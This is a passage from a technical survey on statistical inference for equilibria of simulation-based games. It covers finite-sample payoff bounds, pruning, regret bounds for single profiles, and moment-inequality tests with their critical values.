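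A wide payoff range requires many more samples. Tuyls and colleagues also studied a game with three strategies per player, based on simplified poker with six cards. Payoffs could lie between −13 and 13, and they calculated that $\varepsilon=0.05$ at 95% confidence would take at least 886,000 samples for each pair of strategies. They had 100. The required number grows with the square of $c/\varepsilon$, which is 520 here and only 20 in the ten-strategy example.

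These sample sizes are sufficient but often larger than necessary. In tests on 400 small random games, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues reduced the calculated $\varepsilon$ to 62.5% of its value and found that both inclusions still held for pure equilibria at least as often as guaranteed. They also tried replacing the union bound with Rademacher averages, which estimate the largest error across all payoffs by randomly flipping the signs of the observations. With a 10% error probability, Rademacher averages can improve on the simple formula only in games with more than about 50 million payoffs.

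### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance possible on the interval, $c^2/4$. Many simulated payoffs vary much less. If a payoff has variance $v$, Bennett's inequality, in the form that Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, use, gives the margin

$$\frac{c\,\ln(2N/\alpha)}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2v\,\ln(2N/\alpha)}{m}}.$$

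The first term shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, and the second is small when the variance is small. If payoffs in the ten-strategy example have a standard deviation of 0.1, 171 samples per profile are enough, rather than 1,798. For win-or-lose games between equal opponents, however, the variance is at its maximum, so this inequality gives a slightly wider margin than Hoeffding's.

The variance is usually unknown, so researchers estimate it and widen the margin to allow for error in that estimate. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) uses one margin for all payoffs, based on the largest estimated variance. In one test, on zero-sum games with 30 strategies per player, this reduced the guaranteed bound on payoff error from 0.71 to 0.04 with 40% as many samples. The conditions were favourable because the payoffs spanned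 20 units and the noise only one. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gives each payoff a margin based on its own variance. The algorithm stops sampling a strategy profile as soon as its payoffs are estimated accurately enough.

### Pruning

Progressive sampling with pruning, which Areyan Viqueira and colleagues tested in the same 2020 paper, also saves samples. The algorithm samples in rounds of increasing size, and after each round it drops strategies that the data already exclude from every equilibrium. It divides the permitted error probability among the rounds so that the guarantee holds for all of them together.

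The number of samples that pruning saved depended heavily on the size of the game. For a target payoff error of 0.125 and with the variance-sensitive margins, pruning needed about half as many samples as equal sampling of all profiles when each player had 30 strategies, and 5 to 8% fewer when each had ten. With five strategies, it needed about two-thirds more, because there was little to prune and the extra rounds added samples. Pruning also saved nothing in Grab the Dollar, a game where many profiles have identical payoffs and few strategies are clearly worse than others.

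For pure equilibria, the algorithm can use a more aggressive rule and drop any profile whose estimated regret is already too high. Mishra and colleagues found an error in the original guarantee for this rule. In their counterexample, only one player has a real choice, between $a_1$ with a true payoff of 2 and $a_2$ with a true payoff of 1. The target is $\varepsilon=0.2$. The algorithm drops $a_2$ early, when its estimated payoff is 1.45 with a wide margin of error, and keeps sampling $a_1$ until the estimate for $a_1$ is 1.8. The final estimated regret of $a_2$ is 0.35, within the tolerance of 0.4, but its true regret is 1, above $4\varepsilon=0.8$. This happens even though each estimate was within its margin of error when it was made.

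The error affects only the second inclusion. The set still contains every pure equilibrium, but it can also contain profiles much worse than the original theorem allowed. Mishra and colleagues proposed corrected rules and tested them on zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player. At very small values of $\varepsilon$, their rule for pure equilibria needed less than half as many simulator calls as the algorithm that stops only when payoffs are accurate enough. A stricter rule that also handles mixed equilibria needed over 40% fewer calls than that algorithm.

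This second figure needs care when the aim is to cover all mixed equilibria, because the stricter rule then guarantees $E(u)\subseteq E_{4\varepsilon}(\hat u)\subseteq E_{8\varepsilon}(u)$, with both tolerances twice the usual ones. Restoring the usual tolerances requires halving $\varepsilon$, which roughly quadruples the number of samples and more than cancels the saving in samples. The rule therefore seems more useful for finding one good mixed equilibrium than for covering them all.

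### Checking a single profile

Sometimes a researcher has a candidate equilibrium and only wants to know its regret. *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games* (Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses which of several uncertain options to sample next. Here the options are the strategies a player could use while everyone else keeps to the candidate profile. At each step the algorithm finds the deviation whose gain has the highest upper confidence limit, then samples the strategy that would most narrow the confidence interval for that gain. It stops when the interval for the profile's regret is no wider than a chosen width $W$.

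If two deviations have almost the same gain, the algorithm can stop before determining which is better, whereas methods for finding the best option would continue sampling. In three synthetic tests with 20 strategies and $W=0.05$, it needed fewer samples than uniform sampling and several existing bandit methods. Jecmen and colleagues also applied it to a stock-market simulator with extreme outliers. They set every payoff above the 75th percentile to 1 and every payoff below the 25th to 0, so the interval applies to regret in the altered game, not the original. Any method that relies on a known payoff range can run into this problem.

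An interval for one profile's regret can rule out that profile as an equilibrium if the interval's lower end is above zero, but it gives no information about whether other profiles are equilibria. Bootstrap bounds on regret, which are computed by resampling the data, are often tighter but lack a finite-sample guarantee.

The most recent work also focuses on the profile that the researcher intends to use. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, study games between an attacker and a defender of a computer network, in which estimating each payoff takes many simulator runs. They simulate a small share of the payoffs and predict the rest with a statistical model. Some predictions may be poor, so the largest payoff error, and therefore the usual $2\varepsilon$ bound, can be large.

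They therefore weight each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy concerned. Let $D$ be the defender's true payoff matrix, $\hat D$ its estimate and $\Delta=\hat D-D$. If $(\hat p,\hat q)$ is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, the defender's true regret satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le \max_i(-\Delta\hat q)_i+\hat p^{\top}\Delta\hat q \le 2\max_i(|\Delta|\hat q)_i \le 2\varepsilon.$$

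If the attacker never uses a strategy in equilibrium, errors in the payoffs against that strategy do not affect the defender's regret. The first bound also accounts for the signs of the errors, since regret rises only if the estimates understate the payoff from a deviation or overstate the equilibrium payoff. Over 240 runs, this bound, including an allowance for the solver's own error, averaged a quarter of the usual one. It helps explain the results, but users cannot calculate it in practice because it requires the true payoff matrix.

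Lanier and colleagues also give a computable version. It replaces each payoff not yet simulated with the highest possible value, so it cannot understate the gain from a deviation, and adds a margin for sampling noise. The number of payoffs that matter depends on how many strategies the equilibrium uses. In a 21-by-21 game, 80 of the 441 strategy pairs are needed if each player uses two strategies, and 360 if each uses twelve. When the budget covered only 5% of the pairs, progressive sampling could not drop any profiles. At the same budget, their method found equilibria with an average regret of 0.024 in one synthetic game, compared with 0.091 for the best alternative.

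Their guarantee applies only to the equilibrium that the method returns. The same weighting can also produce a set that covers all equilibria, provided there is a valid margin $\varepsilon_i$ for every payoff. Let $\varepsilon_i(\sigma)$ be the average of player $i$'s margins under the profile $\sigma$, which limits the error in that player's expected payoff. A deviation gain is the difference between two such payoffs, so every true equilibrium satisfies

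$$\hat u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})-\hat u_i(\sigma)\le \varepsilon_i(s,\sigma_{-i})+\varepsilon_i(\sigma)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } s.$$

The profiles that satisfy these inequalities form a subset of $E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest margin. An unsimulated payoff that lies between 0 and 1 can be given an estimate of 0.5 and a margin of 0.5. The set keeps its coverage guarantee, but the data can then rule out few of the profiles that put much weight on that payoff.

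### Small regret and distance from equilibrium

All these guarantees limit the regret of spurious profiles, but not their distance from an exact equilibrium. Suppose two players each start with a payoff of 0.05, and each can raise the other's payoff by 0.90 by giving up 0.01 of their own. Giving always lowers a player's own payoff, so the only equilibrium is that neither gives, and each gets 0.05. If both give, each gets 0.94, and the regret is just 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and accurate estimates, $E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)$ contains both profiles, even though they are as far apart as two profiles can be and each player's payoff is almost 19 times as high when both give.

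More data would eventually exclude the second profile, but the number of samples needed depends on the cost of giving, which the researcher does not know in advance. No fixed $\varepsilon$ is small enough for every game. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues similarly note that the worst equilibria of two games with nearly identical payoffs can have arbitrarily different total payoffs, and that the worst $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game can be arbitrarily worse than the worst true equilibrium. The lowest total payoff in $E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)$, less an allowance for payoff error, is therefore a valid lower bound on the total payoff of any true equilibrium, but it may be far too low.

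## Testing each strategy profile against the equilibrium inequalities

Finite-sample regions are wide because they allow for the worst payoff distribution and for errors in every payoff at once. Testing strategy profiles one at a time gives a narrower region. Each test uses only the payoff comparisons that determine whether its profile is an equilibrium, and it replaces the worst-case bounds with a large-sample normal approximation. This approximation makes the region's coverage approximate too.

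### An equilibrium as a list of inequalities

A fixed profile $\sigma$ is an equilibrium exactly when none of its deviation gains is positive:

$$g_{i,s}(\sigma;u) = u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\le 0\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and pure strategy } s.$$

Once $\sigma$ is fixed, the probabilities are known numbers, and each gain is a weighted sum of payoffs. If $a$ stands for a combination of pure strategies, one per player, then

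$$g_{i,s}(\sigma;u)=\sum_a w_{i,s}(a)\,u_i(a),\qquad w_{i,s}(a)=\big[\mathbf 1\{a_i=s\}-\sigma_i(a_i)\big]\prod_{j\ne i}\sigma_j(a_j).$$

Barbara and colleagues use the same constraints in the opposite direction, to describe all the payoff matrices that make a given profile an equilibrium.

Replacing the payoffs by their sample averages gives an estimated gain $\hat g_{i,s}(\sigma)$. A weighted sum of averages is approximately normal in large samples, provided the payoff observations have finite variance. If the researcher samples each combination $a$ separately, $m_a$ times, and player $i$'s payoff there has variance $v_i(a)$, the variance of the estimated gain is

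$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat g_{i,s}(\sigma)\big)=\sum_a w_{i,s}(a)^2\,\frac{v_i(a)}{m_a}.$$

Sample variances replace the unknown $v_i(a)$. When payoff errors are correlated, the variance formula becomes $w^\top V w$, where $w$ lists the weights and $V$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated payoffs. If each simulator draw yields all the payoffs, it is easier to compute the gain in each draw and take the ordinary standard error of the average gain.

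Some payoffs come from a model fitted to data, such as profits calculated from an estimated demand curve. Canay, Illanes and Velez (2023), in *A User's Guide for Inference in Models Defined by Moment Inequalities*, point out that the standard errors must account for the estimation error from that first step. More simulation runs do not reduce this estimation error.

In the penalty game, each rate is estimated from 200 kicks. At the coin-tossing profile, the kicker's gain is 0.025 and the keeper's is 0.035, each with a standard error of 0.0133, so the gains are 1.88 and 2.63 standard errors above zero. The normal approximation gives fairly strong evidence against this profile, although the regret-based set with finite-sample coverage could not exclude it.

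### Keeping the profiles that a test does not reject

Moment-inequality theory applies to a parameter $\theta$ that satisfies $E[m(W,\theta)]\le 0$, where $W$ is an observation and $m$ is a known list of functions. The region for equilibria follows from this theory if $\theta$ is the profile $\sigma$ and $m$ is the list of deviation gains. The equilibrium set $E(u)$ is then the set of profiles that satisfy all the inequalities.

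For each profile, the null hypothesis is that all its true gains are at most zero. Suppose a test rejects this hypothesis with probability at most 5% when it is true. Test inversion defines the region $C_n$ as all profiles that the test does not reject. Each true equilibrium satisfies its null hypothesis, so $C_n$ covers it with probability at least 95%.

Wiedenbeck and colleagues nearly take this step. They observe that checking a profile generally means testing several payoff comparisons, which raises multiple-testing concerns, but they then use the bootstrap instead. They also note that a mixed profile almost never has zero estimated regret, even if it is a true equilibrium. The test therefore checks only whether the positive estimated gains are small enough to be noise.

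With only one player, the problem is to find the best of several options from noisy measurements. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, also solve it by inversion, testing for each option whether its mean is the smallest. Their tests remain valid with any pattern of ties and any number of options. In a game, the comparison between two strategies depends on what the other players do, so the researcher has to repeat it for every profile.

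### Combining the inequalities into one statistic

Let $t_j(\sigma)$ be the $j$-th estimated gain divided by its standard error, with $j$ running over all players and strategies. Two common ways to combine these ratios are

$$T^{\max}(\sigma)=\max\Big\{\max_j t_j(\sigma),\,0\Big\},\qquad T^{\text{sum}}(\sigma)=\sum_j \max\{t_j(\sigma),0\}^2.$$

Negative gains add nothing to either statistic. The maximum depends only on the clearest violation, while the sum of squares also adds up weaker ones. Canay and colleagues recommend the maximum when there are many inequalities, because its critical value grows much more slowly as their number increases.

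For the coin-tossing profile, the maximum is 2.63. Each player has two gains of opposite sign, so the statistic amounts to one two-sided test per player. Allowing each player a 2.5% error probability gives a cutoff of 2.24, and the test rejects the profile. The sum of squares is 10.5, also above its 5% cutoff, which is below 7.7 however the two players' errors are correlated. (The choice of cutoff is harder when there are many inequalities, some of them far from binding.)

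In the penalty game, the profiles that the maximum test does not reject have the kicker going left with probability between 0.28 and 0.48 and the keeper going left with probability between 0.31 and 0.52. Both ranges are less than a third as wide as those from finite-sample projection.

Dividing by the standard error also helps the test detect inferior actions that are played rarely and so add little to regret. Suppose U is truly better than D, and a player chooses D with probability 0.01. Switching to U gains very little, but the standard error of that gain is small in the same proportion. The ratio of the gain to its standard error is therefore as large as if the player always chose D, so the test can exclude every profile that uses D.

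With three or more strategies, noise can make it hard to detect a small weight on a bad one. Suppose a player gives weight 0.495 to each of two equally good strategies and 0.01 to a third that is worse by 0.2, and each expected payoff is estimated with an independent standard error of 0.02. Switching to either good strategy gains only 0.002, and the estimate of this gain has a standard error of 0.014 because it includes the noise in the comparison between the two good strategies. If we instead compare a good strategy directly with the bad one, the difference is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.028, or about 7 standard errors.

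The remedy is to test the pairwise conditions

$$u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(s',\sigma_{-i})\le 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } s' \text{ that } \sigma_i \text{ uses}.$$

These conditions describe exactly the same equilibria as the deviation gains, so they would be redundant if the payoffs were known. In a sample, they can still sharpen the test. In *Inference on Causal and Structural Parameters Using Many Moment Inequalities*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2013) make the general point that adding a redundant inequality can help if it is estimated precisely.

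The ratio is undefined when the standard error is zero. For example, a player who always chooses U gains exactly zero from "switching" to U, which gives zero divided by zero. *Inference in partially identified models with many moment inequalities using Lasso* (2016) sets a positive estimate divided by zero to infinity, a negative one to minus infinity, and zero divided by zero to zero. In the last case, the inequality drops out of the test. This convention can mislead with win-or-lose data, because 20 wins in 20 games also produce an estimated variance of zero, even if the true win rate is 0.95.

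### Why the covariance matrix has no inverse

Another standard statistic, the quasi-likelihood ratio, takes account of the correlations between the estimates. If $t$ is the list of ratios and $\hat\Omega$ is their estimated correlation matrix, it equals

$$\min_{x\le 0}\,(t-x)^\top\hat\Omega^{-1}(t-x),$$

the squared distance from the estimates to the nearest point where all the inequalities hold. The distance is measured in units that reflect the noise. The statistic can be more powerful than the maximum, but it requires $\hat\Omega$ to have an inverse, and with deviation gains it never does.

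Because a mixed strategy earns the average of what its pure strategies earn, each player's gains, weighted by that player's own mixture, sum to zero:

$$\sum_s \sigma_i(s)\,g_{i,s}(\sigma;u)=u_i(\sigma)-u_i(\sigma)=0.$$

This holds for every list of payoffs, true or estimated. The weighted sum of the estimated gains is therefore zero in every sample. Because this sum has zero variance, the covariance matrix of the estimated gains is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. In the U-or-D game, the two estimated gains are $(1-p)\hat\delta$ and $-p\hat\delta$, which have a correlation of exactly −1 whenever $0<p<1$.

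Switching to pairwise comparisons does not avoid a singular covariance matrix, since many differences are computed from only a few expected payoffs. *Testing Multiple Inequality Hypotheses* (2012) notes that the matrix is singular whenever there are more linear inequalities than estimates used to form them.

The maximum and sum-of-squares statistics avoid the problem because they need only the individual standard errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove their maximum-based tests valid without any restriction on the correlations. Other methods can fail without such a restriction. For finding the best option, *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that one existing proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to stay away from zero. Two trading programs that behave identically in every simulated market violate this condition if the simulator runs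 them on the same random draws.

To use the quasi-likelihood ratio, a researcher can apply an adjustment that Canay and Shaikh describe, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix when its determinant is close to zero. In their simple interval example, the determinant is close to zero only when the interval shrinks almost to a point. For deviation gains, the adjustment would be necessary at every profile.

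Beresteanu and colleagues leave out one outcome probability, which the others determine because the probabilities sum to one. Similarly dropping one gain per player to simplify the test can lose an inequality. If the researcher keeps only the gain from switching to U in the U-or-D game, the remaining condition at $p=0.5$ is $\delta\le 0$, and the test would accept the profile however much better D is.

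It is safer to turn some of the inequalities into equalities before testing. If no gain is positive and the weighted sum of the gains is zero, every strategy that the player uses must have zero gain. If the player uses $m$ strategies, the conditions become $m-1$ equalities between their expected payoffs and one inequality for each unused strategy. If the payoff estimates have independent noise, the covariance matrix of the payoff differences is invertible.

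The test in *Simple Adaptive Size-Exact Testing for Full-Vector and Subvector Inference* (Cox and Shi, 2019) can then be used. It compares the quasi-likelihood ratio with a chi-squared cutoff whose degrees of freedom equal the rank of the inequalities active in the sample. The test requires no simulation, which saves time when it must be repeated at many profiles. For the coin-tossing profile, the two equalities give a statistic of 7.06, above the 5% cutoff of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom.

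### A tie between U and D

In the U-or-D game with $\delta=0$, every $p$ is an equilibrium, and we can calculate exactly the gap between coverage of each equilibrium and coverage of the whole set. Let $Z$ be the estimate $\hat\delta$ divided by its standard error, so $Z$ is approximately standard normal.

For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the two ratios are $Z$ and $-Z$. The maximum is $|Z|$, and a 5% test has the usual two-sided cutoff of 1.96. At $p=0$, where the player always chooses D, the only real deviation is to U. The test is one-sided and rejects when $Z>1.645$. At $p=1$ it rejects when $Z<-1.645$. Each of these tests wrongly rejects its profile with probability 5%, but they do so in different samples:

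| Value of $Z$ | Profiles kept | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.96 | Only $p=0$ | 2.5% |
| −1.96 to −1.645 | All except $p=1$ | 2.5% |
| −1.645 to 1.645 | All | 90% |
| 1.645 to 1.96 | All except $p=0$ | 2.5% |
| Above 1.96 | Only $p=1$ | 2.5% |

Each individual $p$ is in the region in 95% of samples, but the region contains the entire equilibrium set in only 90%. In half of the failures, only one endpoint is missing. Even then, if the missing endpoint is $p=0$, a researcher would wrongly conclude that every equilibrium uses U with positive probability.

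Using the cutoff 1.96 at the pure strategies as well restores 95% coverage, because the region is then all of $[0,1]$ whenever $|Z|\le 1.96$. Filling in missing endpoints would also work in this game, but not when equilibria are isolated. Suppose two players each pick one of three options and receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This game has seven isolated equilibria, four of them mixed. In large samples the test almost always keeps the three pure ones, because deviating from them clearly lowers a player's payoff. But it can reject each mixed equilibrium in up to 5% of samples, so the probability of losing at least one could be as high as 20%.

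In general, coverage of the whole set requires control of what statisticians call the familywise error rate. As Canay and Shaikh explain, the probability of even one false rejection, over all the true null hypotheses together, must be at most 5%. A single cutoff $c$ achieves this for the maximum statistic if

$$P\Big(\max_{\sigma\in E(u)}T^{\max}(\sigma)>c\Big)\le 0.05.$$

The set $E(u)$ is unknown, but a cutoff that works for all profiles certainly works for the equilibria. One such cutoff follows from the linearity of the gains. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no weighted sum of payoff errors can exceed its own standard error by a factor of more than

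$$\sqrt{(\hat u-u)^\top V^{-1}(\hat u-u)},$$

and the square of this quantity has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom, where $N$ is the number of separately estimated payoffs. Taking $c$ as the square root of the 95% chi-squared quantile therefore covers every profile at once, a device known as Scheffé's method.

In the U-or-D game, only $\delta$ is uncertain, and the method gives a cutoff of exactly 1.96. In the penalty game, four rates are uncertain, and the cutoff rises from 2.24 to 3.08, which widens the kicker's range from 0.28–0.48 to 0.23–0.52. With 200 separate payoffs, the cutoff is 15.3, which is too large to be of much use.

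A researcher can do better by refining the cutoff in steps. The researcher first simulates the payoff errors and sets the cutoff at the 95% quantile of the largest ratio of error to standard error over all profiles. The researcher then discards every profile whose statistic exceeds the cutoff, recomputes the quantile over the remaining profiles, and repeats until no more are discarded. This keeps the 95% coverage. While all the equilibria remain, the current cutoff is at least as large as the one for the equilibria alone, so a true equilibrium can be discarded only in samples where that smaller cutoff would also have discarded one.

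Work on other problems also supports accepting the extra width. *Set coverage and robust policy* (2021) describes a choice among a finite list of actions in which a region designed to cover each point separately, rather than the whole set, is clearly undesirable. *Adaptive Confidence Sets for the Optimal Approximating Model* (2008) likewise requires a region to contain all the best candidate estimators. It describes this requirement as particularly suitable when several candidates fit equally well but look different, which also applies to a game with several equilibria.

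### Reporting the region

A region of strategy profiles is easy to draw for the penalty game, which has only two free probabilities. For larger games, the usual solution is to project the region onto one probability at a time. The lowest and highest probabilities of a given deck among all the profiles in $C_n$ form an interval for that deck's equilibrium weight. If $C_n$ covers the whole equilibrium set with probability 95%, the intervals for all decks contain their equilibrium weights simultaneously with at least that probability. An upper end of zero means that no equilibrium uses the deck. Canay and colleagues note that the intervals are typically conservative, because the region has to cover all the probabilities at once and each interval concerns only one.

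Projecting onto a player's equilibrium payoff takes an extra step because the payoff from each profile is also estimated. The researcher can add the equality $u_i(\sigma)=v$ to the equilibrium inequalities, test pairs $(\sigma,v)$, and report the range of $v$ among the pairs that are not rejected. Taking the range of estimated payoffs over $C_n$ would ignore the error in those estimates.

The most direct way to compute the region is to test each point on a grid. Canay and colleagues used 1,401 points for each of two parameters, almost two million in all, but abandoned the grid in a version with six parameters. In a game with two players and ten strategies each, varying the probabilities in steps of 0.1 gives 92,378 mixed strategies per player and about 8.5 billion profiles. Looking only for equilibria in which both players use the same mixed strategy reduces the number of profiles to 92,378.

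The grid also has to become finer as the sample grows. If each rate is estimated from 200 kicks, the kicker's range is about 0.2 wide, and steps of 0.01 are adequate. With two million kicks per rate, the range would be about 0.002 wide, and the same grid could miss the region. Profiles with unused strategies need separate attention because their tests have fewer binding inequalities and often lower cutoffs.

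Alternatively, one can use an optimiser to find the smallest and largest values of a given probability for which the test does not reject. These problems are usually non-convex, so the optimiser may stop at a local optimum. Canay and colleagues generally found the results consistent with a grid search, but Matlab, Python and R gave different answers in one specification where the parameters of interest were nonlinear functions of others. Stopping too early makes the reported interval too short, which lowers its coverage.

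Two-player games have a structure that makes the search easier. The comparison between two of the kicker's choices depends only on the keeper's mixture, and the reverse is also true. Once the researcher specifies which strategies each player uses, the pairwise inequalities therefore split into separate conditions on the two mixtures. With one cutoff $c$ for all profiles, each condition on the opponent's mixture $y$ has the form

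$$\sum_t y_t\,\hat d_t\le c\,\operatorname{se}\Big(\sum_t y_t\,\hat d_t\Big),$$

where $\hat d_t$ is the estimated payoff difference when the opponent plays the pure strategy $t$. The right-hand side is not linear in $y$, but it is at most $c\sum_t y_t\operatorname{se}(\hat d_t)$. Using this larger bound makes every condition linear. The region grows somewhat and keeps its coverage, and linear programming finds the exact ends of each interval.

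The number of cases still grows exponentially, because a player with $k$ strategies can use any of $2^k-1$ combinations of them. Two players with ten strategies each have about a million pairs of combinations, which is feasible to check, but with twenty strategies each they have about 1.1 trillion. In games with three or more players, the comparisons are also no longer linear, because they involve products of the other players' probabilities.

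## Critical values that keep coverage uniformly valid

The cutoff for testing a profile depends on how many deviations are close to profitable. If 20 alternatives are almost as good as the strategies in use, noise could make any of them look profitable and cause a false rejection, so the cutoff must be higher than if all but one were clearly bad. The researcher does not know which case applies, and at every sample size there are games in which it cannot be determined from the data.

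### Slackness in standard errors

Suppose a simulator makes $n$ independent draws, each of which yields every payoff. Fix a profile, and let $g_j$ be its $j$-th true gain and $\tau_j$ the standard deviation of that gain in a single draw. In large samples, the ratio of the estimated gain to its standard error is

$$t_j\approx Z_j+h_j,\qquad h_j=\frac{\sqrt n\,g_j}{\tau_j},$$

where $Z_j$ is standard normal noise. At an equilibrium every $h_j$ is at most zero. An inequality with $h_j=0$ is binding, and one with $h_j<0$ is slack by $|h_j|$ standard errors.

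The correlations between the $Z_j$ are easy to estimate, but the distribution of the maximum statistic also depends on the $h_j$. The natural estimate of $h_j$ is $t_j$, and its error is $Z_j$, which has a standard deviation of 1 at every sample size. More data give a better estimate of $g_j$, but $h_j$ multiplies $g_j$ by $\sqrt n$, which cancels the improvement. As Canay and Shaikh explain, the available tests differ mainly in how they deal with the unknown $h_j$.

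Consider a player who stays out of a market for a known payoff of zero, and who could instead choose B or C. The estimated payoffs of B and C have independent errors. B is truly worth zero, and C is worth $-\delta$. If $\delta$ is large, only B matters and the 5% cutoff is 1.645. If $\delta=0$, both matter and the cutoff is 1.95. A researcher who believes that double ties never happen might always use 1.645. Staying out is an equilibrium, and the test keeps it with probability

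$$\Phi(1.645)\,\Phi\!\left(1.645+\sqrt n\,\delta/\tau\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\tau$ is the standard deviation for C. For every fixed $\delta>0$ this tends to 95%, so the method is pointwise valid. But when C is worse by only a tenth of a standard error, coverage is 91.2%, whether $n$ is a hundred or a million. The worst case is 90.25%.

Plugging in the estimates does not help. Suppose the researcher replaces each $h_j$ with $t_j$, or with zero if $t_j$ is positive, and simulates the statistic with those values. When B and C are both worth exactly zero, this test rejects the equilibrium about 6.5% of the time, because the cutoff drops whenever sampling error makes one of them look bad.

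Uniform validity also requires some restriction on the distributions. Suppose a deviation gains 1 in 999 draws out of 1,000 and loses 999 in the remaining one. Its true mean gain is zero. In about 90% of samples of 100 draws, the loss never occurs, every observation is +1, the estimated variance is zero and the test rejects. The usual condition excludes such cases by requiring that extreme observations contribute little to the variance, uniformly over all the distributions allowed:

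$$\lim_{\lambda\to\infty}\ \sup_P\ E_P\!\left[\left(\frac{X_j-g_j}{\tau_j}\right)^{2}\mathbf 1\!\left\{\left|\frac{X_j-g_j}{\tau_j}\right|>\lambda\right\}\right]=0,$$

where $X_j$ is the gain in one draw. For a region of profiles, the condition must also hold uniformly over the equilibria. Simulators with rare, enormous losses can violate it in practice.

### Treating every inequality as binding

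The most cautious choice sets every $h_j$ to zero. The cutoff is then the 95% quantile of $\max_j Z_j$, which the researcher can simulate from the estimated correlation matrix. This is the least favourable case, because making any inequality slack can only lower the statistic. The test is therefore uniformly valid and has no tuning parameter.

Without the correlations, the researcher can use the Bonferroni cutoff $\Phi^{-1}(1-0.05/p)$ for $p$ inequalities, which is 2.81 for 20 inequalities and 3.48 for 200. For comparison, a pure profile in a two-player game has 18 deviation inequalities if each player has ten strategies and 198 if each has 100. With independent errors, the exact cutoffs are almost the same, at 2.80 and 3.47. If all 200 inequalities are copies of one another, simulation gives the correct cutoff of 1.645, while the Bonferroni cutoff is still 3.48.

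The loss of power is large when most inequalities are slack. Suppose a false profile has one deviation whose true gain is 3 standard errors, the other 199 deviations are far from profitable, and all errors are independent. The cutoff of 3.48 detects the violation 32% of the time. No 5% test can detect it more than 91% of the time, according to a formula that Canay and Shaikh report for the most powerful test against a known alternative. If the researcher could reduce the list to five relevant inequalities, the cutoff would fall to 2.33 and power would rise to 75%. Reaching 80% power takes a true gain of 4.32 standard errors with the higher cutoff and 3.17 with the lower one, so the higher cutoff requires about 86% more draws.

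Even so, no other method is better in every game. Canay and Shaikh note that, with normal data and a known covariance matrix, the all-binding tests are admissible, meaning that no other test of the same level is at least as powerful against every violation and more powerful against some. The methods below gain power when many inequalities are slack and lose a little when few are.

### Subsampling and moment selection

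In subsampling, the researcher computes the same statistic on many subsets of $b$ draws and takes the 95% quantile of the results as the cutoff. For large-sample validity, $b$ must grow with $n$ while $b/n$ goes to zero. An inequality that is slack by $|h_j|$ standard errors in the full sample is slack by only $\sqrt{b/n}\,|h_j|$ in a subset, so in large samples the cutoff is at worst too high. With 10,000 draws and subsets of 100, an alternative that is worse by 10 standard errors in the full sample is worse by only one in a subset.

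Results can depend heavily on $b$, and Canay and Shaikh cite simulations in which subsampling works well for some choices of $b$ and poorly for others. Whether subsampling is uniformly valid also depends on the application. *Debiased Inference for Bounding Wage Inequality with Many Controls* (2026) notes that subsampling can cover a whole identified set uniformly under known conditions, but the paper's theorem covers only a fixed distribution. The proof fails when an inequality approaches binding at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, as C does when its loss is a tenth of a standard error.

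Generalized moment selection instead sorts the inequalities directly. Andrews and Soares (2010), in *Inference for Parameters Defined by Moment Inequalities Using Generalized Moment Selection*, introduced a class of such tests. In its simplest form, the researcher chooses a threshold $\kappa_n$, drops every inequality with $t_j\le-\kappa_n$, and treats the rest as binding:

$$\hat c=\text{95\% quantile of }\max_{j:\,t_j>-\kappa_n}Z_j.$$

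The threshold must go to infinity, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$. One choice is $\kappa_n=\log n$, which is about 6 for 400 draws.

This works even though nobody can estimate $h_j$ accurately. If an inequality is slack by a bounded number of standard errors, the growing threshold eventually exceeds that slackness plus the noise in $t_j$, so the test keeps the inequality. The test therefore drops only inequalities whose slackness grows without limit, and these cannot produce the maximum. Treating the kept inequalities as binding can only raise the cutoff. In the supplement to their paper, Andrews and Soares use this argument to prove that coverage is uniformly valid. They also prove that, under further conditions, the worst-case coverage equals the stated level, so the method is not needlessly conservative in the limit. Coverage is still well above 95% in some games, and it tends to one at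 a pure equilibrium where every switch strictly lowers the player's payoff.

Andrews and Soares compare power against false parameter values that approach the true ones as the sample grows. Under their conditions, moment selection is at least as powerful as subsampling, and subsampling is at least as powerful as treating every moment inequality as binding. The first ranking requires tuning parameters for which $\kappa_n\sqrt{b/n}$ goes to zero, and Canay and Shaikh point out that it can reverse otherwise.

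In finite samples, the choice of $\kappa_n$ is largely arbitrary. The function $\sqrt{\log n}$ also satisfies the conditions but gives about 2.4 for 400 draws, so an alternative estimated to be worse by 4 standard errors drops out of the calculation under this choice but stays in under the other. A low threshold also risks dropping inequalities that truly bind. With two independent binding inequalities, the test rejects 5.8% of the time instead of 5% at a threshold of 1, but the excess is negligible at a threshold of 2.4.

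Andrews and Barwick (2012), in *Inference for Parameters Defined by Moment Inequalities*, choose the threshold from the data and add a correction to the cutoff to restore the correct size. The threshold does not grow with the sample, so the theory accounts for selection mistakes. The correction is hard to compute because it has to work for every combination of slackness. They approximate the worst case by checking only combinations in which each inequality is either binding or infinitely slack, a shortcut they support with extensive numerical evidence but no proof. They provide values for up to ten inequalities at the 5% level, fewer than the 18 for a pure profile in a two-player game with ten strategies each.

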